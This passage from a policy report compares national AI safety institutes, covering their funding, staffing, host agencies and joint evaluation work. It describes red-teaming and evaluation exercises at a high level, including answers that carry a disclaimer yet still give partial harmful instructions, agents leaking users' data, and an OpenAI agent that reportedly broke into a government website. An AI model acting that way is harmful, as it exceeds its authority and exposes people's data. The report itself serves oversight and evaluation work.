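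At the launch, the first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would not hinder Korean companies. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around it, and each presented what it could contribute. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported at the time that the institute was short of staff and limited by being attached to ETRI. Kim has continued to describe the institute in similar terms. When it signed a memorandum with its Canadian counterpart in July 2026, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) quoted him calling the institute a "sherpa", a guide towards a safe AI era.

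The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives South Korea's institute a legal basis. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, whose tasks include analysing risks, studying evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. It also allows the state to fund the institute, without setting an amount. The arrangements between the Japanese institute's host and the ministries contain no equivalent provision. However, Article 12 does not require the government to run or fund the Korean institute, and the tasks it lists do not give the institute a right to test companies' models.

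It is unclear whether money and staff followed. The institute is the harder of the two to judge because there are no good public figures for its headcount or budget to compare with the shortage reported at its launch. The government's broader priorities are only weak evidence. South Korea's AI action plan for 2026–2028, published a month after the act took effect, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and lists twelve strategic areas, from computing infrastructure to culture and defence. None is named after safety, though some safety work could fall under several of them.

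### A forecast made from news reports

Between August 2025 and May 2026, the Korean institute published four forecasts of where the debate about AI safety was heading. For the fourth, described in Korea AISI's *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), analysts studied major news coverage from February to April 2026. They treated terms as points in a network and measured each term's centrality in three ways. Weighted degree adds up the strength of a term's links to other terms. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms, and betweenness centrality measures how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others.

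"Governance" was the first term to lead on all three measures. In the previous three forecasts, "risk", "United States" and "regulation" had each led on only two. The analysts took this as a sign that debate had moved from who should lead on AI safety to how to make it work. Experts on policy, industry and geopolitics then used the results to outline three possible futures, one of which centred on benchmarks and continued monitoring of models after release.

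The forecast needed people who could analyse text and people who knew the policy debate, but no evaluators, no access to developers' models and hardly any compute. Its main finding is also open to doubt, because news coverage reflects what journalists choose to write about, and the act had just come into force in Korea. An institute with no technical capacity could publish such a report every quarter. It could also produce a Korean edition of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review, as Korea AISI did using its own experts as translators. The translation was released in March 2026, after the next edition had come out in English, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026).

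In January 2026 Korea AISI also hosted American officials and scientists for four days of talks, convened by the US State Department, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its account of the meeting, the institute described evaluating AI agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they can act without affecting real systems. Its researchers were also generating weapons-related test prompts automatically and building software for large-scale benchmarking and red teaming. This work requires evaluators and some compute, and the institute would be unlikely to exaggerate it in front of specialists from American national laboratories.

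Outsiders can't see the results, though, or learn which models the researchers used. Secrecy makes sense for the weapons-related findings, but the institute could more easily publish its work on detecting deepfakes.

The two institutes compared their methods in October 2026, at a two-day workshop with 30 researchers and engineers. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, while the Japanese side mostly presented trials in fields such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day, the Japanese side explained its project to build shared safety benchmarks for the Japanese language, and the Korean side described red teaming with inputs other than text. The modest difference in emphasis fits their hosts, since the Korean institute developed among research laboratories and the Japanese one in an agency that serves companies and ministries.

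### What a host agency provides and what it costs

A government can open an institute quickly by placing it inside an existing agency. IPA gave the Japanese institute an office, some staff, and a way to receive grants and hire contractors. Hiramoto also runs IPA's digital infrastructure centre. Through its partner bodies, the institute can reach specialists it could not have hired in its first year. One is Satoshi Sekine, who belongs to both the institute and the National Institute of Informatics and presented the overall plan for the benchmark project at a public event in May 2026. The project has eight working groups, on subjects including bias, information leaks and AI agents.

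ETRI had more to offer in technical work. The organisation chart in ETRI's *Organization* lists the institute alongside laboratories for AI computing and other fields. ETRI researchers also spent more than five years developing an international standard on testing AI systems, so ETRI had expertise in the subject before the institute existed. This doesn't show that the institute may use ETRI's computers or that those researchers work for it. But its evaluators can at least find colleagues who understand their work, which is an advantage for a small team.

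One drawback of putting the institutes inside existing agencies is pay. In its annual report, AISI Japan complained that limits on public-sector pay made recruitment hard when AI specialists were scarce in Japan and abroad. The ruling party's committee wanted the institute to be able to hire on its own authority and pay more than civil service salaries. The Korean institute recruits through ETRI's website, so ETRI's terms presumably apply to its staff too.

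The loss of autonomy is clearest in Japan. AISI Japan called itself a "virtual organisation" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and said its many layers of oversight made it hard to react quickly. A company considering sharing an unreleased model would want to know exactly who could see it, and an institute whose staff also work for other bodies may struggle to answer. The April paper proposed using security clearances to control information, which would help.

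The arrangement also divides responsibility. The Cabinet Office leads on AI policy, but IPA answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and giving the Cabinet Office joint control of the institute would require changing the law. The Cabinet Office found that the institute had not become the command centre for the national laboratories, which do their own AI safety research and are not obliged to follow it. Relying on stronger partners got the institute started, but it also meant that for two years nobody urgently needed it to have its own evaluators.

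## Singapore, France and India: institutes formed from existing research bodies

Japan and South Korea opened small new offices inside larger agencies. Singapore, France and India created even less, forming their institutes largely from existing bodies. Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute in May 2024. In January 2025 France grouped four public bodies under one name, and India announced a hub that would work with partner institutions. By late 2026 Singapore's institute had run tests with several foreign counterparts. France's had a work programme and new related research funding, but its members were still hoping for closer relations with developers. The progress of India's institute is much harder to judge.

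### Singapore chose a centre that already had money

In June 2022 Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, announced a national Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency responsible for the country's digital economy, gave it S$50 million. The government Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* lists privacy protection, trusted data sharing and digital identity among the centre's subjects. Testing advanced AI models doesn't seem to have been the centre's main purpose.

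The Digital Trust Centre became Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Singapore and the other signatories had agreed in Seoul the day before to link their institutes, so the summit very likely influenced the timing. The title, remit and division of labour were new. IMDA has overall responsibility, sets basic policy and deals with foreign institutes, while the centre and IMDA share the technical work.

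The designation does not seem to have brought new money. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page attributes the centre's funding to the same S$50 million grant, which began on 1 October 2022. *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* (Aw) reports that the grant covers five years, which works out to S$10 million a year. That is worth less than the American institute's US$10 million, and it also has to pay for research on topics such as data sharing. The centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust, but that target doesn't show how many evaluators it has. If the government doesn't renew the grant, it should run out around the end of September 2027.

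Even so, the institute already had researchers, premises and several years of funding when it got its name. Singapore also had some experience of AI testing, though much of it was probably in IMDA rather than at the university. Aw's article on the 2022 funding describes government plans for AI testing and certification programmes, and work with partners on a first version of a testing product.

Singapore therefore fits the studies of recoupling better than most institutes do, because its researchers were already at work.

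### What Moonshot does when it runs a test

Singapore's testing platform, Moonshot, is open source, so other evaluators can inspect and reuse the code. Such a platform sends prepared prompts to a model, stores the answers and scores them. This automates the repetitive work, but people still have to choose which harms to look for, write or translate the prompts, and decide what counts as a failure. If the prompts are badly chosen, the score will be meaningless however well the software works.

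The network's multilingual exercise in February 2025, which Singapore led, shows how the work is divided. Adan and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The participating institutes discussed which categories of harm to test.
2. Singapore's staff turned the categories into an annotation guide, which tells people how to label a model's answers consistently.
3. They ran the tests in ten languages on their own platform.
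4. Institutes with the relevant language skills labelled and analysed answers, as Kenya's did for Kiswahili.
5. Singapore's staff supplied a calculator for the metrics and led the overall analysis.

The platform in this exercise was presumably Moonshot, which the institute says it used for the network's multilingual tests of AI agents.

Answers can be hard to label. In Kiswahili, for example, some models added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A careless reader, or a program that searches for refusal phrases, could count such an answer as safe.

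Evaluators often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score the tested model's answers because labelling by hand is slow. The judge may score the same behaviour differently in different languages. If it missed more harmful answers in Malay than in English, for example, the tested model would look safer in Malay than it was. Singapore's institute has worked with its Canadian counterpart to study how consistently these judges score across languages. It has also worked with the Japanese institute on translating local safety benchmarks.

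Singapore's institute worked with South Korea's to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks. An agent that arranges a meeting might need to read someone's calendar and messages, and could pass on more of their contents than the task required. Such leaks can happen without an attacker or an especially powerful model, so an institute can usefully study them in products already on sale.

Through these bilateral projects, Singapore's institute tests models outside the network's large exercises. It also runs workshops and red-teaming challenges for partners in South-East Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific region, and studies social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It can therefore teach methods to other institutes, which one would not expect of an institute that existed mainly in name.

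Its developer access is more doubtful. The institute's description of its work includes no pre-release tests or agreements with AI companies, and none of the projects described would obviously need them. The description also doesn't include how many evaluators or how much compute the institute has. Its evaluations show that it has some of each, although a multilingual test run through a company's ordinary paid interface needs little compute.

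### France joined four bodies without creating a fifth

France launched its institute, INESIA (the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI), on 31 January 2025, less than a week before the Paris AI summit events began. INESIA has no legal personality, and the government created no new organisation to run it. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme at Inria, the national computer science institute, described INESIA in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) as a way for existing bodies to work together with a common strategy.

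The four members are Inria, the cyber security agency ANSSI, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The economy ministry's directorate for enterprises and the General Secretariat for National Security and Defence supervise them. An institute without legal personality presumably can't employ anyone or receive a grant in its own name, so its capacity is whatever its members choose to contribute.

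There is good reason to suspect that France's creation of INESIA was symbolic. According to Campus France, the government's agency for promoting French higher education, INESIA was meant to let France "play a full role in the international network of AI Safety Institutes", but France had already been a founding member of the network for two months when INESIA was created. The summit also gave safety little prominence, and Kore and Dhawan complain that it reduced safety to a side event.

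But the members already had experience in the field. LNE (2025) reports that it has measured AI systems for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations, on language processing, image processing and robotics. Le Voyer said Inria had been working with the other bodies on AI evaluation and risk for more than a year before the launch. By July 2025 France was running tests in the network's exercise on agents. So the launch seems to have given a name to cooperation that had already begun.

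LNE's 1,500 evaluations need careful interpretation because most of them probably concerned systems very different from today's frontier models. Measuring how accurately a system translates speech or recognises objects requires discipline and good statistics, which are useful for any evaluation. But it doesn't require knowing how an attacker would use a language model, or how to draw out abilities that a developer has tried to suppress.

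INESIA's remit is also unusual. Le Voyer stressed that it works within the EU's AI Act and covers every type of system the act regulates, including ones that are neither generative nor advanced. It is meant to supply measurements and test protocols for legal requirements such as reliability, robustness, cyber security and transparency. One early project was a public ranking of language models in French, which used questions from the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam. The ranking helps buyers choose a model but gives little information about whether a model is dangerous. It would be unfair to judge INESIA only by its tests of frontier models, because these are a small part of what it promised to do.

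### The French work programme for 2026 and 2027

INESIA published its first work programme about a year after its launch. Its members had been active in 2025 but had not set out their main plans, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026). The programme has eleven projects, grouped into three thematic strands and one shared strand.

| Strand | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation | Evaluation tools for at least 16 national regulators; quarterly meetings on the AI Act; an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content; methods for testing the cyber security of AI products |
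| Systemic risks | Reviews of research and safeguards, and new test data, for large-scale risks; similar work on AI agents; participation in the international network |
| Performance and reliability | Open challenges on specific evaluation tasks |
| Shared work | Research monitoring; annual scientific meetings; software and hardware for evaluating AI systems |

The regulation strand is the most concrete. ANSSI had led SEPIA, the project on AI products, since 2025, and work on cataloguing known attacks had begun. The plan is to turn the catalogue into evaluations and penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a product. Outside auditors would do the testing, and ANSSI would contribute the method and the expertise to judge the results.

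The work on systemic risks was at an earlier stage. It is meant as a counterweight to AI companies' assessments of their own models, covering risks such as cyber-attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. LeMagIT's claim that people generally have to rely on the companies' word about these risks was fair for France at the time, but it is exaggerated given what the British institute has published. The members planned to identify promising research, assess safeguards and assemble test data, which is preparation for testing models.

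The plan to build evaluation software and hardware is the best evidence of what INESIA lacked. Its members have their own laboratories, and Inria works closely with GENCI, the national supercomputing organisation, so France is not short of computers. But a year after the launch, the four members were still planning shared equipment. LeMagIT also criticised the programme for setting no public dates for the most important results, which makes it hard to tell whether INESIA is late.

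### New research money, and the missing access to models

In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The money comes from France 2030, a national investment plan. Le Voyer had named an Inria-led research programme as one of INESIA's missions at the start of 2025, so this is probably that programme, launched about 20 months later.

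The programme adds real resources, but it pays for research, which is only part of what an institute needs. A researcher with a three-year grant to study evaluation methods may not be free to spend two weeks testing a model before its release. If INESIA wants to do such testing, as the British institute does, it will need a way to call on these researchers at short notice.

Political interest in AI security grew during 2026. On 17 July France and Germany agreed in Bonn to cooperate more closely on evaluating advanced models and to strengthen the EU's AI Office, which supervises those models under the AI Act. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) noted that their declaration specified no projects or funding. The article also called INESIA a "future" institute a year and a half after its launch. This may have been a slip, which is easy to make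 because INESIA has no legal existence.

In October President Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI (Loupia, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, 2026). In November he brought governments and companies together behind the Paris Declaration, published in French as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026). Neither the meeting nor the declaration gave INESIA a right to examine a model, and *Segurança internacional da IA* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

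That November, Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, said that evaluation needs closer relations with AI developers, who may refuse to share information such as a model's weights, according to Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence*. He thinks that evaluators earn those relations through scientific credibility, and that developers will find a public institute worth talking to if it has good test benches of its own.

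The staff explanation predicts this order, with evaluators and methods first and access last. In Britain and Japan, agreements with developers came first. Good tests might still help an institute keep or extend access, because developers benefit when a tester finds a flaw. Sportisse may also have an advantage that Singapore lacks, because the AI Office has legal powers to demand answers from developers and France could become useful to it.

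### India's hub and the languages tested without it

India announced its institute in the same month that France launched INESIA. Kore and Dhawan place it in a second wave of institutes, along with those of countries such as Canada and Brazil. The institute was to be a hub working with partner institutions, which is a sensible design for a large country whose researchers are spread across many universities.

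The announcement did not bring India into the international network. The network's exercise on agents in July 2025 included Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues report that automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, though they caution that they can't tell from the records whether the division of work caused the errors. Still, Indian evaluators could have checked the scores in two of the three languages, so an institute with even a few of them could have contributed to the network.

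A hub whose university partners do the work on project grants can look productive without being able to test anything itself. Its reports might describe deepfake detectors or bias tests that its own staff could not rerun or update. Japan's institute had this problem with its contractors' software. Adan and colleagues also argue that project funding is poorly suited to evaluation, because evaluators need a permanent team and dependable compute to follow models across versions. All twelve African projects in their study ran on time-limited resources.

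Judging India's institute requires knowing which partners received money, what they delivered, and whether the hub has evaluators who could continue the work when the grants end. India's hosting of the global AI summit in February 2026 doesn't show any of this, since a government can host a summit without a working institute. The network's exercises don't show it either, because India was absent. The Indian case is not yet evidence that the hub model works or that it fails.

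### The founding method and the strength of the underlying bodies

Singapore and France show that creating an institute by designation does not reliably indicate a lack of technical capacity. Neither government created a new research organisation, yet both institutes helped run tests within about a year, with support from bodies that already employed researchers.

However, the strength of the existing bodies doesn't fully explain how quickly the institutes progressed. France seemed to start with more, including a national cyber security agency, a leading research institute and a laboratory that had completed 1,500 evaluations, but it took about a year to publish a joint work programme. Within six months of its designation, Singapore's institute was one of three leading the network's first joint test.

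How each government arranged the bodies seems to be part of the explanation. Singapore made one agency responsible, with one research centre as its technical partner. France had to coordinate four members with their own missions, under two supervisors, one interested in business and the other in national security. Singapore also had Moonshot, a tool that suited the network's exercises, whereas much of the French members' experience was in other kinds of testing.

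Another possible explanation is that France had different priorities. An institute that has to help 16 regulators apply a law will spend less of its time on joint tests of language models. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of organisation, tools and mandate, and the comparison would be more informative if either institute published how many people work on evaluations.

An institute formed by designating existing bodies also starts without whatever those bodies lacked. There is no sign that the Digital Trust Centre or INESIA's members had regular access to unreleased models before designation, and the new title did not give it to them.

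## Canada: an institute with a modest budget

Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so it did not exist in name only. But over half of that money went to a research organisation that awards grants to outside scientists. Two years later, there is still no public record of the institute running a model test by itself.

### How the first C$50 million divides

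François-Philippe Champagne, then innovation minister, signalled at the Bletchley summit that he was interested in an institute, and the government's April 2024 budget set aside the C$50 million, according to The Logic. He launched the institute on 12 November, just over a week before the international network first met. The timing suggests that the government wanted an institute in time for the meeting, but it probably didn't fund the institute just to join the network, because it had committed the money a month before countries agreed in Seoul to link their institutes.

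According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the institute is part of the federal innovation department, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. Its abbreviation, CAISI, is the same as that of the renamed American institute. The budget averages C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 to 8 million, which is somewhat less than the American institute receives and probably less than a tenth of what the British one has.

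The institute's research has two streams. Outside scientists propose projects to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs the national AI research programme. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, including ones on cyber security or with foreign institutes.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR received C$27 million for its stream. That is 54% of the total. The remaining C$23 million, about C$4.6 million a year, has to cover the office, the National Research Council's projects and any computing. The government hasn't published how it divides this money, or how many people and how much compute it pays for. If each employee cost C$200,000 a year, C$4.6 million would pay for 23 people and leave nothing for computing. This is an upper limit on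 the number of staff the budget could support at that cost, not an estimate of the institute's size.

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000. If its C$27 million also covers five years, it spent less than half the yearly average, which is unsurprising for a first year. One project is developing a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and another is working on safeguards for people who use companion chatbots. The closest to an AI safety institute's usual work is a study by the Vector Institute, a national AI research centre in Toronto, of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

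Grants are a reasonable way to spend a small budget in a country with many good AI researchers, most of whom would probably not take a government job. But, as in India's hub model, the testing experience stays with the grant-holders, and the government would still lack people it could ask to test a new model at short notice.

### Research projects and a supporting role in joint tests

The fullest official account of the institute's own activity is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects including deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and AI model benchmarks and evaluations. Some of this work needs evaluators, and the Council has more than 20 years of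 experience in applied AI, so the government very likely employs people who can test a model, but the briefing doesn't name any model they tested.

Canada has been most active in the international network. Its institute co-leads the network's research on AI-generated content with Australia's and published a research agenda on the subject in July 2025. It also hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver. In the joint tests led by Singapore and Britain, it contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, the last of which partly made up for the absence of an Indian institute. However, the reports on those tests do not record Canada running any models.

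The lack of testing matters more here than in Japan, whose institute was not tasked with testing at first. The Logic reported at the launch that the Canadian institute's mandate included testing models, although officials had not decided which risks to check for or whether to seek access before release. After two years, the institute has no documented test of its own, which leaves a gap between its mandate and its practice. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the institute could have kept some results private. But a minister's briefing on the institute's achievements would be a natural place to mention any tests, even without the results.

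### What the 2026 strategy and budget added

In June 2026 the government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, commits C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to track risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The amount is the same as in 2024, but the word "expand" suggests that the money is additional.

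Headlines made the safety institute's funding increase look larger than it was. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes more than C$200 million for four bodies: the safety institute and Canada's three national AI research centres, Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. The safety institute's share is C$50 million, at most a quarter of the money. Of the total, C$130 million is for turning research into businesses, and the government also promised about 70 more research chairs.

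The strategy runs for five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), but it gives no period for the C$50 million. If the new money also covers five years, the institute's budget doubles to about C$20 million a year until the first grant runs out around 2029. That would be similar to what the American institute had in 2026, including its temporary loan. The announcement also doesn't divide the money between outside grants and the institute's own staff. If the government used the 2024 proportions again, C$27 million would go to outside researchers and the institute would gain less than C$5 million a year.

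Budget 2026, released on 5 November, seems to have added nothing for the institute. *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG's summary of the budget's AI measures, lists no new money for it. The summary includes an item as small as C$6.2 million over four years for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body, so it would probably have included any substantial sum for the institute.

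In September the Canadian government announced C$150 million for LawZero, three times what the strategy gave the institute. LawZero is a non-profit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Germany is contributing €100 million. When a journalist asked Evan Solomon, the AI minister, about existential risk that month, he cited the institute's C$50 million as evidence of action, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). So the institute's modest budget reflects the government's priorities more than a shortage of money for AI safety.

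Canada also has no AI law for the institute to support. When the government launched the institute, ministers were proposing an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died and the 2026 budget proposed no successor. The budget proposes spending C$176.3 million over five years on a new commission to oversee online safety and privacy, including some duties for chatbot companies. The commission might need the institute's evaluators, or it might hire its own.

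### What the agreements with Korea and Britain require

Of three agreements Canada has made with foreign institutes or governments, only the one from July 2025 has a published sum of money.

| Agreement | Commitments | Only to be explored |
|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2025 | C$1 million from Canada for alignment research | None reported |
| South Korea, July 2026 | Exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations; hold regular consultations; support common standards | New tools and methods for testing AI |
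| UK, October 2026 | Cooperate on security standards; share more information; hold regular exchanges on models' capabilities and evaluation methods | Staff exchanges; coordinated evaluations |

The C$1 million went through CIFAR to the British institute's Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants and computing for work on making AI systems behave as intended. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports total funding of $29 million from all partners, so Canada paid about 3%. The agreement supports useful research but doesn't give the Canadian institute any staff or computers.

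The Korean memorandum requires little more than regular talks. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the two institutes will exchange information and expertise, particularly on AI-generated content, which both have studied. The announcement includes no budget, deadline, staff exchange or joint test. An institute could learn from such an arrangement whether it had good evaluators or only policy staff.

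Canada's renewed partnership with the United Kingdom could be more useful. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says the two governments will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In principle, Canadian officials could learn what British tests found in a model without testing it themselves, though the British institute's agreements with developers may limit what it can pass on. This would help the government understand the risks but wouldn't make its own institute better at finding them.

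The staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations are the parts most likely to build capacity. A Canadian evaluator who spent six months in London would learn to run a test that the Canadian institute has not yet documented running. The governments have promised only to explore these ideas. They first announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024, before Canada had an institute, and the October statement still describes Canada's contribution as research and Britain's as testing and evaluation. This division of labour is sensible, but if it continues, Canada will have less reason to develop its own tests.

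### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The institute's most public assignment arose from an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not alerted the police, and the shooter had evaded the ban with a second account. After Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive in March, the government said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

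On 10 April Solomon said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). Less than three weeks later he had to correct this, saying that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", which included negotiations over sensitive information about algorithms (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). No report by the institute seems to have become public since.

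Solomon wanted to know how OpenAI decides when a conversation is dangerous enough to report, which concerns the company's policies and its human reviewers. He pointed out that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter and that people had chosen not to tell the police. An auditor could investigate that without running the model, so even full access to the protocols would not have been developer access in the usual sense. The episode shows that a minister can get a foreign company to negotiate with a small institute when public anger is high, but also that the institute had no existing agreement that settled what it could see.

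In 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models, to collaborate on safety research and testing. Cohere could be a good partner for an institute that is learning to test, because it is also in Canada and the American government has less influence over it than over American developers. But the Canadian government has since announced that it will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. If the institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, its report would embarrass a company that the government partly owned. This gives the institute good reason to publish how it tests Cohere's models.

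For models from other countries, ministers have sought international arrangements. In September Solomon described a "technology stability board" that would test models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had proposed modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Such a board might get access that Canada could not negotiate alone, and would need evaluators from its members. It might also become a reason not to build capacity at home. By December Solomon still would not confirm that the board would be created. Canada also signed the Paris Declaration in November, alongside Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), but the declaration leaves developers to decide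 what testing to allow.

### The C$2 million after the December attack

On 3 December 2026, Solomon announced a further C$2 million for the institute to research new cyber defences, AI-enabled attacks, the security of AI agents and tools to detect threats earlier. Days before, the government had said that an AI-enabled cyber-attack had hit some of its systems. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an online export control system, according to Global News (2026).

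The C$2 million is a fifth of the institute's original annual budget, or a tenth if the June money has doubled that budget. Solomon did not say over what period it would be spent, and it isn't clear whether it is new or part of the C$50 million from June. It would pay for ten projects at the average size of CIFAR's 2025 grants. It could instead pay for ten researchers for one year, or two for five years, at C$200,000 a year each.

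The C$2 million most probably funds projects. Solomon described topics and intended results but mentioned no permanent posts, computers or access to models. The sum is also small for four research topics. It could still add some capacity if the National Research Council used it to build a test environment for AI agents that later projects could reuse.

The announcement partly fits the idea that crises make institutes grow, since the money came within days of the attack and the minister linked the two. But there is no sign that anyone asked what the institute had tested or whether it could have helped, and its larger increase had come six months earlier. That increase came four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which may have helped the institute's case. But the strategy was long overdue by then, and the government had consulted on it in 2025, so the shooting was probably not the main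 cause.

The attack might lead to more spending on cyber defence, though not necessarily at the institute. Reporters asked Solomon whether the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, also needed more money. He didn't answer directly, but suggested the prime minister might have more to announce.

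## Australia: testing that began before the institute existed

Australia helped other countries test AI models before it had an AI safety institute. It was a founding member of the international network in November 2024, and Australian researchers contributed to the network's exercises on languages and AI agents in February and July 2025. Ministers did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. It is a small branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with about A$30 million over four years. A year later it had some technical staff but was not known to have run a test of its own. By then an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, and ministers had responded by planning a much bigger role for the institute.

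### Who did the testing in 2025

Australia's AI Safety Institute credits "expertise from Australian researchers" for the country's part in the exercises, but its website doesn't name them. Those researchers may not have run any models, since Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and Australia led neither. But Australians could have run some tests too, as the French did in July. The public record supports only the claim that Australia had people who could help with someone else's test.

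Some of them probably worked at CSIRO, the national science agency. The institute now lists CSIRO as a technical partner, alongside the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs released through freedom of information requests, is the best evidence on whether these people and their tools moved into the institute. In November 2025 officials told ministers that the institute's work on monitoring risks and dealing with foreign partners was already partly in place. The officials still had to recruit technical staff, buy computer systems and set up testing, and they promised in-house tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026. They would have had less to do if they were taking over an existing testing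 team, so the institute seems to have inherited policy work and international contacts while the researchers stayed where they were.

### An institute in place of regulation

The briefs also help explain the timing. Officials wrote that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitments under the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It came nine days before the network met in San Diego. Recognition abroad was clearly part of the motive, though Australia had already belonged to the network for a year without an institute.

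Domestic politics probably mattered more. The government had dropped its plan for binding rules, so it had an obvious reason to want an institute it could cite as evidence that it was acting on AI safety. It had spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and the consultation had found existing laws inadequate. According to IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, the proposal disappeared after Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister in May 2025. The National AI Plan, published a week after the institute's announcement, relied on existing laws instead. Officials called the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach", although it would have no power to regulate.

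The institute's funding makes it less likely to be purely symbolic. The department's February 2026 brief lists A$29.8 million over four years from the 2025–26 financial year, plus A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Ministers and the press usually rounded the first figure to A$29.9 million. The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, or roughly US$5 million, half of what the American institute receives. Unlike Japan's one-off supplementary budget or Singapore's grant, the Australian funding has no end date, so the institute can offer permanent jobs.

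### Four teams and a late start

Under the February brief, the institute has four teams. One tracks new capabilities and harms, one does technical evaluation, one advises agencies and regulators, and one handles requests and information passing between the institute and the rest of government. If each employee cost A$250,000 a year, the budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. If the teams were equal in size, seven or eight of those people would be evaluators. The number could be higher if the department favoured the technical team in recruiting, as it was supposed to under the November plan.

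The department advertised for a general manager in December 2025 and was also advertising for a head of research and testing by January. Kate Conroy became general manager in May 2026. Australia's public broadcaster, ABC News (2026), learned of her appointment from two unnamed sources before the department confirmed it. Conroy is a philosopher who had worked on AI policy for the Queensland government, and she kept her post as the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*. Her background suits an institute that mostly advises government, but it is little evidence of whether the institute can test models, which depends more on the head of research and testing.

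The institute probably missed its April deadline for in-house testing. Conroy started after the deadline had passed, and on 25 May the department still described the institute as "currently being established".

Better signs that the institute has evaluators appeared later in the year. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the department, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the government had already hired Australians working in Silicon Valley to come home and join the institute, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. The institute also says it has in-house technical specialists. Both claims come from the government, and neither includes a number. The only tests the institute describes on its website are the network's joint exercises. There is no public figure for its compute.

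### Agreements with Anthropic and Britain

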